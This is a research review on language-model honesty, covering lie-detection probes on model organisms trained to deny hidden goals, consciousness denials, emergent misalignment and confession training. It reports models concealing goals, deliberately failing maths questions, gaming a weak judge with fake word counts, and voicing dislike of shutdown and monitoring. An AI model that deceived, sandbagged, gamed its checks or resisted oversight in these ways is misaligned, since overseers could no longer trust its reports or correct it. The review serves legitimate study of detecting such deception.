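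A biased fact-checker could produce the same gap, but this one agreed well with human judgement. Its ratings of news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average rating from professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. A group with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with its verdicts on all 80 claims they reviewed.

Lin and colleagues describe the pro-Trump model as more dishonest, but their results only show that it was less accurate. It may represent its inaccurate claims as true, or it may represent them as false and have made them anyway because they supported its case. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the gap reflects imbalances in what the models "know". Asking the same models neutral questions about the same claims would help separate these explanations. Pressure to persuade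 can also lower accuracy whichever side a model argues for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) rated 81% of models' political claims as accurate, but one method of making models more persuasive lowered that share by about two percentage points.

Models may also treat parties differently when they aren't arguing for a side. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models with questions that contained false assumptions about German parties. A GPT model rejected falsehoods about the far-right AfD more strongly than those about other parties, even where it knew little about the subject. Among questions where it firmly held the correct belief, it did best on those about the AfD (57%), followed by the left-wing party Die Linke (52%). The first result suggests that the model tends to reject claims about the AfD regardless of what it knows. The second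 suggests that it may reject falsehoods more easily when a party's positions are more extreme.

Training for truthfulness can change a model's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score other models' answers, on several popular truthfulness datasets. The reward models tended to become left-leaning. This may be due to the choice of statements in the datasets, so it doesn't show that a truthful model must lean left. Developers who train a model to be truthful still need to check its accuracy on claims that favour each side.

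## Does truthfulness about the world extend to what a model says about itself?

The sentence "I have no hidden goal" is true of most models and false of a few, and its wording doesn't show which kind produced it. Anyone can look up what happened in Tiananmen Square, but checking a claim about a model's goals requires knowing how its developers trained it. Nobody has verified answers for checking claims about its feelings. The model may also lack accurate information about itself, so a false self-description could be a lie or a mistake.

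Even in arithmetic, a model can be right about the world and wrong about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can fail to accurately describe the mechanisms they use for calculations. A model that adds two numbers correctly may give a false account of how it did so, perhaps because its training text describes how people add.

Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood can rank many false denials of hidden goals above honest denials, but when set to raise few false alarms, they miss more than half of the false denials. The evidence on denials of consciousness is much weaker.

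### Can a model look inward?

The most familiar kind of self-knowledge is knowing which questions one can answer. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) reports that Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can tell which questions they are likely to answer correctly. A model could do this without looking inward, by judging a question's difficulty from how obscure the names in it are, as an outsider could. People use similar shortcuts, such as judging whether they remember something by how familiar it feels.

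Researchers have since tested for a stronger ability, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel but other people have to infer from what you say or how you look. A model would have privileged access if it could report something about itself that an outsider couldn't work out equally well from the same text.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of what the first had done. But Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that a model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned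 to those sentences no better than other models' answers did. Models were also no better at estimating their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than a different model given the same text.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment on whether models can report the strength of their own beliefs. Each prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it represented the true answer and the false one, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. But a simple classifier was right 50% and 55% of the time using only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome",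 before the model had processed them. The model may therefore have learned which kinds of names go with which label, without consulting its beliefs.

Other experiments alter a model's activations directly, so the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Lindsey added vectors representing particular concepts to the activations of Claude models, which sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues repeated this with four open models and also tested prompts that pushed the model towards a concept without adding a vector. The models often misreported these prompts as tampering with their activations, so they may only detect that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that injecting a concept made models much more likely to answer "yes" to some absurd questions related to the task.

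Still, a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while changing the activations, and the models' reports changed accordingly. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether this counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is too long, and it would be accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

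We can judge whether a model is truthful about itself without settling this dispute. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models later reported those weights accurately. They may have stored the weights as facts about themselves instead of observing their own decisions, but the reports were true either way. Likewise, a model that remembers having a hidden goal can lie about it, whether or not it can inspect its own activations.

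### Establishing that a false denial is a lie

Researchers test lie detectors on such denials using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal that they deny. But training a model to deny something doesn't guarantee that the denial is a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex. A detector that finds no lie in either of these cases is working correctly, but a test would count the result as a failure.

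Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. Many were based on Llama-3.3-70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without special training. When asked yes-or-no questions about its goals, the ordinary model answered yes to having a hidden objective but no to having a secret one. It also claimed to have four behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20% of questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of these questions.

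Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing it and collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. They had another model lightly edit the answers, then trained the original model on the edited answers without the prompt. The seven behaviours include assuming that every user is a woman, flattering people who seem to work at Anthropic, and deliberately failing mathematics questions asked in English. Each organism states its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

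The researchers discarded denials whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Since the organisms had learned to write such reasoning, it was weak evidence on its own, so the researchers also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French requires a choice between *allé* and *allée*, depending on the speaker's gender. In 60% of such cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one, the gender organisms treated the user as having the gender they were trained to assume. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, including ones disguised as interview puzzles.

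This is better evidence of belief than earlier model organisms provided. But the method is unavoidably circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that are detectable in at least some setting, which excludes any model that never reveals its belief anywhere.

### Two studies of the same hidden goals

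Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these denials with the same detectors on prompted lies, in which an instruction or other pressure leads a model to misstate a fact it knows. Two of the detectors were linear probes or similar small classifiers. One was trained on true and false statements, and the other, called Did-You-Lie, was trained on the model's answers when asked whether it had just lied. A third detector used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The median scores were:

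| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it clears, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. The first probe still ranked the organisms' answers fairly well, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chats was in the wrong place. A judge model that could read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this comparison favours the judge because the researchers had kept only denials whose reasoning revealed the belief.

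The training seems to have made the lies harder for the Did-You-Lie probe to detect. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model with the gender instructions, this probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The other two detectors did poorly on the prompted model too, so they apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie even without the training.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues, in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on seven of the same organisms and one of their own. They distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the conversation, from introspective ones, which a reader can identify only by knowing what the model believes. Contextual falsehoods are easy to label, and the same labels work for every model. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half containing a falsehood, in 28 families, and trained probes almost entirely on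 falsehoods that a reader could identify from the transcript or common knowledge.

Their most elaborate probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the user's last message and the model's reply. To test it on an organism, the researchers took a denial, removed the reasoning that preceded it, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They subtracted the probe's score when the reply was "No" from its score when the reply was "Yes", which cancels features of the conversation that affect both. The probe had to distinguish false denials of the organism's own goal from honest denials of goals that other organisms have.

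They compared the probe with the organism's own answer to the same question, measured by the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes":

| Hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Organism's own answer, AUROC | Lies the probe caught at about 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflecting requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
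| Inventing citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Favouring itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Failing mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The two studies seem to disagree more than they do, partly because one emphasises balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold and the other AUROC. At a fixed threshold, the axial probe also misses many lies, catching a median of 40%. But the probes still differ when the metric is the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared them on the seven shared behaviours, using AUROC for both and honest answers to control questions. The median was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe did better on every group of organisms except the mathematics one, where it was slightly worse.

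The improvement came from both the architecture and other differences, including the training data. The Did-You-Lie probe reads one token at one layer, and its training lies were all about which country a city is in. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained equally simple probes on their own data, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. It is therefore unclear how much the new data helped, but the larger probe added at least 0.08. Combining simple linear probes from several layers may work nearly as well. With the question about truthfulness added, the combination had a median of 0.90 and the axial probe 0.91.

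These results are good evidence that a probe can detect a lie that isn't visible in the text. In one comparison, two organisms denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the axial probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The results are weaker evidence that one truth direction covers both statements about the world and a model's statements about itself. About three-quarters of the training transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered accurately, so the probes were already trained on many true and false statements by models about their own conduct. The transfer was mostly from statements about conduct visible in the conversation to statements about goals that weren't visible there.

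The organisms' own answers did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91. When asked whether it was truthful, an organism that has just denied its goal tends to give "No" a higher probability than one that has denied a goal it doesn't have. It may still answer "Yes", but the difference in probability is usually enough to rank lies above honest denials. The training to conceal the goal therefore didn't fully extend to the follow-up question, and the probe may be using much the same information that the model partly reveals in its answer.

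Another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues concerns why a model gave an answer. They chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and its probabilities usually ranked the switched answers correctly. Both these probabilities and the axial probe were close to perfect in the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. By contrast, earlier findings described in the survey showed that models acknowledge using such hints in only a minority of their written reasoning. But a switched answer is also one the model would normally consider wrong, so a probe for ordinary factual truth might do equally well without detecting any self-knowledge.

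### A goal that belongs to one persona

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their own organism so that its denial of a hidden goal would be false with enterprise customers and true with free ones. One line of its system prompt identifies which kind of customer the user is. The organism recommended a fictional company called Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about AI chips to enterprise customers, and never recommended it to free customers. It denied having a hidden goal in both cases.

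At the same threshold, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. This is plausible because the organism was trained to behave like the original model in that context. But the weights do contain the goal, so a free customer who asks about it gets a misleading answer about the model as a whole. Whether the answer is true depends on whether "you" refers to the model or to the persona that is replying. Some trace of the goal may remain even with free customers, since the AUROC for them was 0.745, well above chance.

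The mathematics organism may be a less deliberate example. Hollinsworth and colleagues noticed that "I am trained to underperform" tends to appear in its reasoning instead of "I underperform", and suggest that it doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when asked without a mathematics question first. To test this, they first gave it a mathematics question and left its answer in the conversation. The probe's AUROC on the denials that followed rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

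This rise has at least two possible explanations. The example may have activated a belief that was previously absent, or it may have given the model evidence against its own denial, which would make the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. In the original test, the organism stated the goal in its reasoning just before denying it, but the researchers removed that reasoning before applying the probe. A belief that existed mainly in the written reasoning would have disappeared with it. Explaining a detector's failure by saying that the model didn't hold the belief is also risky, because the detector could then never be wrong. Other evidence here reduces this risk somewhat. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80.

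### Trained denials of consciousness

Developers also train many ordinary assistants to deny or play down having feelings, preferences or consciousness. DeTure measured how often 115 models do this across 4,595 conversations. In each conversation, DeTure asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then had it respond to that prompt, describe the quality of its thinking while doing so, and rate the experience on 16 scales.

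The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied inner experience in 18.0% of the later surveys. Models that denied having preferences were several times as likely as the others to deny inner experience. Rates varied by developer, from nearly zero for Meta's Llama models to 82–95% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models. The wording of the question also affected the rates. GPT-5.1 denied preferences 5% of the time but inner experience 85% of the time.

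DeTure calls this trained misrepresentation because models deny having preferences but then choose prompts. But a program that picked prompts at random would also choose one when asked, so choosing isn't strong evidence of a preference. DeTure acknowledges that the benchmark measures the coherence of self-reports, not their accuracy, and that its labels can count "the question is genuinely uncertain" as a denial, but this answer may be the most accurate one available.

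A probe might show whether a model represents its denial of consciousness as false, even if nobody knows whether the model is conscious. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested this on eight open models. They asked questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" about humans, language models in general and the model itself. In Qwen3-32B, a logistic regression probe gave an average probability of 0.98 that "yes" was true for humans but 0.07 for the model itself. A probe trained only on ordinary facts, such as the locations of cities, gave 0.98 and 0.06. The model's denials therefore look sincere, at least by the standard used for its statements about ordinary facts.

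These readings might only reflect what the model was about to say, but two results count against that. The main probe's outputs stayed fairly stable when the researchers instructed the model to answer "yes" to everything. The probe also classified as false the model's denials that it knew about subjects such as fraud and hacking. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe's training data included similar denials about drugs and explosives, all labelled false, so the probe might have learned to classify any denial of hazardous knowledge as false. Two other kinds of probe, including one based on the two truth directions of Bürger and colleagues, didn't classify these denials as false, and their outputs largely followed the instruction to answer "yes".

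A model that sincerely denies being conscious could still be wrong, since it may have absorbed from its training text the claim that language models aren't conscious. Models can also misunderstand the question. Llama-3.1-70B gave an average probability of 0.58 to having senses such as smell and touch, which it lacks. Models that write out their reasoning often seem, from that reasoning, to have taken "you" to mean the user.

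Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, reached a different conclusion by steering Llama-3.3-70B. They prompted the model to keep focusing on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. It answered yes 96% of the time when they suppressed features of its activations associated with deception and role-play, and 16% of the time when they amplified them. Its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA was also higher with suppression (0.44) than with amplification (0.20). Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may belong to a general axis of honesty, and that models may be role-playing when they deny experience.

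If so, this would be an unusually direct link between truthfulness about the world and about the self. But the TruthfulQA scores compare suppression with amplification, not with the unaltered model, so amplification may have made the model worse. Suppression also produced no claims of consciousness unless the model was told to focus on its own focus. If the model's ordinary denials were lies that these features sustain, we'd expect suppression to produce such claims without that instruction. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering may change what the model believes about itself instead of making it more honest.

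DeTure argues that a model trained to misrepresent its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. The study measured only denials of preferences and experience, so it didn't test this claim. The argument relies on other experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. DeTure proposes future work comparing denial rates with the accuracy of models' written reasoning. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) accepts that trained denials are poor evidence about consciousness but doesn't extend that distrust to all self-reports.

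Interventions that change what a model says about itself can also change its other opinions and preferences. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, deleted the direction associated with refusals in three small models. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of their own minds rose from 2.2 to 4.8, and their ratings of animals' minds rose from 4.0 to 5.6. Their scores on general reasoning didn't change. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which models trained to claim consciousness also began to express sadness about being shut down and dislike of having their reasoning monitored. Neither experiment shows a change in honesty.

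The available comparison between model families doesn't support DeTure's prediction either. Llama models almost never denied inner states in DeTure's conversations, yet Llama-3.3-70B often confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have. Qwen 3.5 models denied inner states most of the time, and the one Cooney and colleagues tested almost never made such false confessions. This may only mean that Qwen models tend to deny things about themselves, which makes them look accurate whenever the right answer is no. A proper test would train two copies of one model, teaching only one of them to deny inner states, and compare their answers to checkable questions about themselves, including some where the right answer is yes.

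## Does training for honesty or dishonesty in one domain carry over to others?

Training a model on one subject can change how honest it is about others. Two censored Qwen models became more truthful about Chinese politics after being trained to answer honestly about unrelated subjects. In other experiments, a model trained to admit giving wrong answers to school questions also revealed secret instructions, and models trained on bad medical advice lied more often under pressure. But training a model to admit falsehoods seems to work much less well when the model may not represent them as false, as with invented statistics.

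### Dishonesty after training on bad answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues first reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Other researchers got the same effect by training on incorrect medical advice, flawed financial advice and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. This misbehaviour isn't necessarily dishonest, though, because a model could give harmful advice that it internally represents as good.

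Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested honesty more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and trained comparison models on normal versions of the same data. They tested the models on the benchmark of Ren and colleagues, which compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. On the part about providing facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. It was 38.0 after wrong medical advice and 55.1 after correct advice. On the part about disinformation, insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics raised it. Learning wrong facts can't easily explain the drops by itself, because a model that had only done that should repeat those facts with or without pressure.

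A second test, DeceptionBench, has the model reason in writing and counts it as deceptive when the reasoning matches its belief but the answer contradicts it. Before any of this training, Llama was deceptive in 26.9% of cases. Afterwards the rates were:

| Subject of the training | Normal data | Subtly bad data | Severely bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
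| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

These percentages imply only about 180 test cases, so a gap of less than about nine points between two models could be due to chance. Only severely wrong medical advice produced a larger gap. Severely insecure code barely changed the rate.

Very little bad data may be enough to make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary training examples. A share of 1%, or about 100 examples, cut the honesty score for providing facts by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama, compared with the original models. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate was 18.9% with no bad data and 22.8% with 2%, a difference of about seven cases. Llama's rate didn't clearly rise until the share reached 30%. The large effect at 1% therefore comes from one small model on one part of one benchmark. Both models kept their general abilities at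 the shares tested, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't reveal the change in honesty.

Feedback from users might have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues had Llama act as a therapist for simulated users, then trained it on the conversations those users rated most highly. Its deception rate was 27.9% when all the users were benign, 30.5% when 10% were biased, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were. The effect of a small biased minority is uncertain, since the rate was lower at 20% than at 10%.

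### Learning to own up

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple mistakes, then questioned it about secret goals. Their training data used 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The model learned to produce both the answers and the honest replies, so it also learned to give some false answers.

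The test tasks were very different. In one, the model books travel for conference visitors while following a secret instruction to use only American Airlines, even though the flights cost far more. The system prompt contains the secret goal and tells the model to keep it confidential. Li and colleagues scored the model's admissions with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

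Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden goals that the model admits. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden goal and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, and ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed none.

A model that confesses in these tasks is also disobeying its system prompt, so the training may have weakened obedience as well as strengthened honesty. In a separate test, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues traced this drop to the training on false answers. When they trained the model only on the admissions, it stopped revealing any details and detected far fewer hidden goals on two tasks. The training on false answers was therefore important for the confessions, even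 though it also weakened obedience.

Another variation makes disobedience a less likely main explanation. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and built two datasets with the same format. In the first, the assistant called an answer true when it was true. In the second, it called an answer true when the model believed it, even though it was wrong. Training on the first dataset mostly failed to make the model confess hidden goals, while training on the second largely succeeded. For honesty to carry over, the model apparently has to be trained to report what it believes, which fits Lu's finding that probes transfer between mathematics and films by tracking what a model judges to be true.

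The prompts in these tasks contained the secrets, so the model only had to repeat them. A goal acquired through training might be harder to extract. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations.

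Dietz and colleagues added a second, honest persona to a model using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The original model answers with the adapter off, and the persona then reviews the answer with the adapter on, marking it as a pass or a fail. To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour, such as telling the model not to upset an essay's writer. Claude could see which prompt had produced each answer, so its reviews contained information that an outside reader would lack.

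The persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. Without the adapter, the model admitted to none of the exploits. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the same answers flagged 46.1%, but it hadn't had the review training, so this comparison doesn't show how much inside knowledge helped. The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge because they often named the invented quirks, which weren't in the review training. Overall accuracy stayed at 96.0% when Dietz and colleagues left out the four training topics most like reward exploitation, including sycophancy.

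When the adapter stayed off until the review began, accuracy dropped to between 85% and 87%. Some of the success may therefore come from processing the answer again with altered weights, not just from reading what the original model had computed.

### The exception for invented statistics

Dietz and colleagues also trained personas on some topics and tested them on others. In Qwen3-14B, the personas were 93.9% accurate on the training topics and 90.6% accurate on the rest, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for linear probes. But the personas were very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless their training had included such statistics.

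Dietz and colleagues suggest that reporting an invented statistic requires a different kind of self-knowledge. A model that flatters a user or exploits a scoring rule is knowingly acting against the user's interests, but a model that invents a statistic may not represent it as false. To report the invention, it would have to distinguish figures it recalled from figures it made up. Applying a truth probe to the invented figures could help test this hypothesis. If it's right, the failure arises because hallucinating differs from lying, and more practice at admitting lies would not fix it.

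OpenAI found a similar weakness while studying confession training, which it introduced in late 2025. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to give those that score well. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it did. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it earned by cheating on the main answer.

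In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect a model not to learn to cheat on the confession too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but a truthful account of the trick is easy to give and check. If that account convinces the judge 80% of the time, training favours honesty in the confession.

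One of their experiments supports this. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate throughout training, ending close to 100%.

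Confession training also made the model more likely, on most tests outside the training data, to admit that its misbehavior had made it fail an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, in which the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule that would block its deployment. Confessions were also less reliable when the model had failed out of confusion than when it had misbehaved intentionally.

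These experiments all improve a model's reports about its conduct, which is narrower than making it honest. GPT-4.1 pursued its secret goals just as successfully after learning to confess them. Barak and colleagues also describe confessions as a way to report misconduct rather than prevent it. Someone who asks one question without requesting a confession might not benefit.

### Losing the habit of admitting ignorance

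Training can also make a model less honest even when the training data contain no misconduct. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model then became much more likely to invent an answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, probably because it had learned from the training data to answer every time.

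The fine-tuned model's activations still distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Linear probes trained on the original model achieved high AUROCs on the fine-tuned one. The model also began admitting ignorance again after only 60 small updates on examples of such admissions. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge of its own limits intact but damages its expression of that knowledge. However, the probes could be detecting odd wording or implausible assumptions in the questions, which a model might recognise without any knowledge of its own limits.

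To repair the model, they then found the neurons that mattered most for admitting ignorance and least for answering HotpotQA questions, restored those neurons' original values, and adjusted them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned model. By their measure, this recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty. The table shows results on five question sets. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions the model refuses minus the percentage of answerable ones it refuses.

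| Test | F1 before repair | F1 after repair | Refusal gap before | Refusal gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 | 68.3 | 23 | 18 |
| Non-existent concepts | 35.5 | 71.9 | 14 | 36 |
| Unanswerable versions of real questions | 32.4 | 71.7 | 17 | 38 |
| Known and unknown questions | 68.5 | 82.9 | 50 | 62 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | 69.4 | 51 | 60 |

The refusal gap is more informative than F1, because a model that refuses every question still gets an F1 of 67 if half of them are unanswerable (50% precision, 100% recall). On FalseQA, the F1 rose but the gap shrank, so the repaired model mainly refused more often and became slightly worse at choosing when to refuse. On the other four tests, the repair also improved its choices. Shi and colleagues used FalseQA to show the rapid recovery, so some of that recovery may have been a general increase in refusals.

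Fine-tuning on medical exam questions produced a similar pattern. The repair raised F1 on all five tests and barely changed accuracy on the medical questions. In more than one subject, then, the knowledge needed to admit ignorance seems to remain after training, even when the model stops using it.

### A character, a direction or a format?

One explanation for these effects is that training selects which character the model imitates. A model learns to imitate many kinds of writers from its training text, and when it is then trained to give bad medical advice, the easiest change may be to imitate someone who gives bad advice about everything. If so, training a model to give careful, honest answers in one subject should make it more careful and honest in others.

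*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, tested whether training for good behaviour carries over. Two models received the same reinforcement learning except for 5% of the compute. For one model, that 5% went to training on realistic conversations in 12 domains, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 tests that weren't part of the training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

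In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception in written reasoning and reward hacking in code. This is good evidence that behaviour carries over between subjects, because the tests covered different subjects from the training and often different tasks. It is weaker evidence about honesty in particular, because the training rewarded beneficial behaviour in general.

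Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on tests of conduct and found an average rank correlation between tests of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but much less than we would expect if a single character governed all of a model's conduct. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code can describe their own code as insecure, which a thoroughly dishonest model would presumably hide.

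Another possibility is that training shifts a model's activations along one direction that affects honesty in every domain. To look for such a direction, Zolfaghari (2026, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*) trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on incorrect ones. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly. In four of the models, the probes worked nearly as well on exam questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics.

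But the same direction performed close to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, and a general honesty direction should still work after rewording. Fine-tuning also leaves a trace in the activations whatever the answers contain. Probes can detect this trace with an AUROC of about 0.99, although it seems largely separate from the signal for correct and incorrect answers. Steering along the direction gave no reliable evidence that it affects what the model writes. The results of Shi and colleagues also fit poorly with this explanation, since the signal for unanswerable questions stayed in place while the model's behaviour changed. At least in that case, the training must have changed how the model uses the signal.

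Training may only appear to carry over because the model learns a response format. For example, it could learn to always give an answer, which could account for most of the lost admissions of ignorance. It might similarly learn to reply "No" whenever someone questions its conduct, which would look like a confession. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence against this explanation for confessions, because their two datasets had the same format and only the one that matched the model's beliefs worked well. Their trained model also falsely admitted a hidden goal at most 1% of the time. But format still mattered, since the model confessed more readily when the questioning began with a multiple-choice question, and more often denied having a goal or refused to answer when the questions were open-ended.

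These explanations can all be partly right. A character might consist of several directions in the activations, and a particular format might bring it out. The evidence for a shared character is strongest for general good or bad conduct, while the evidence on confessions suggests that the model learns something narrower, a habit of reporting its own assessment.

### What varied training selects for

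None of these explanations predicts how much a habit will spread. Some researchers have therefore borrowed a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's weight. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers mention uncertainty, and that w is 1.5 for these answers and 1 for the others. The covariance of w and z is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 and the average w is 1.1, so the share of answers that mention uncertainty rises by 0.08 / 1.1, or about 7 points, to 27%.

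Training can make a trait more or less common without rewarding or penalizing it directly. In simulations, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits became more common when they happened to accompany good answers and rarer when they accompanied bad ones. Admissions of ignorance could disappear in the same way if guessing scores better, even if no developer intends to discourage honesty. But the equation describes only the answers given in training. A trait will appear in a new domain only if whatever produced it in training also operates there.

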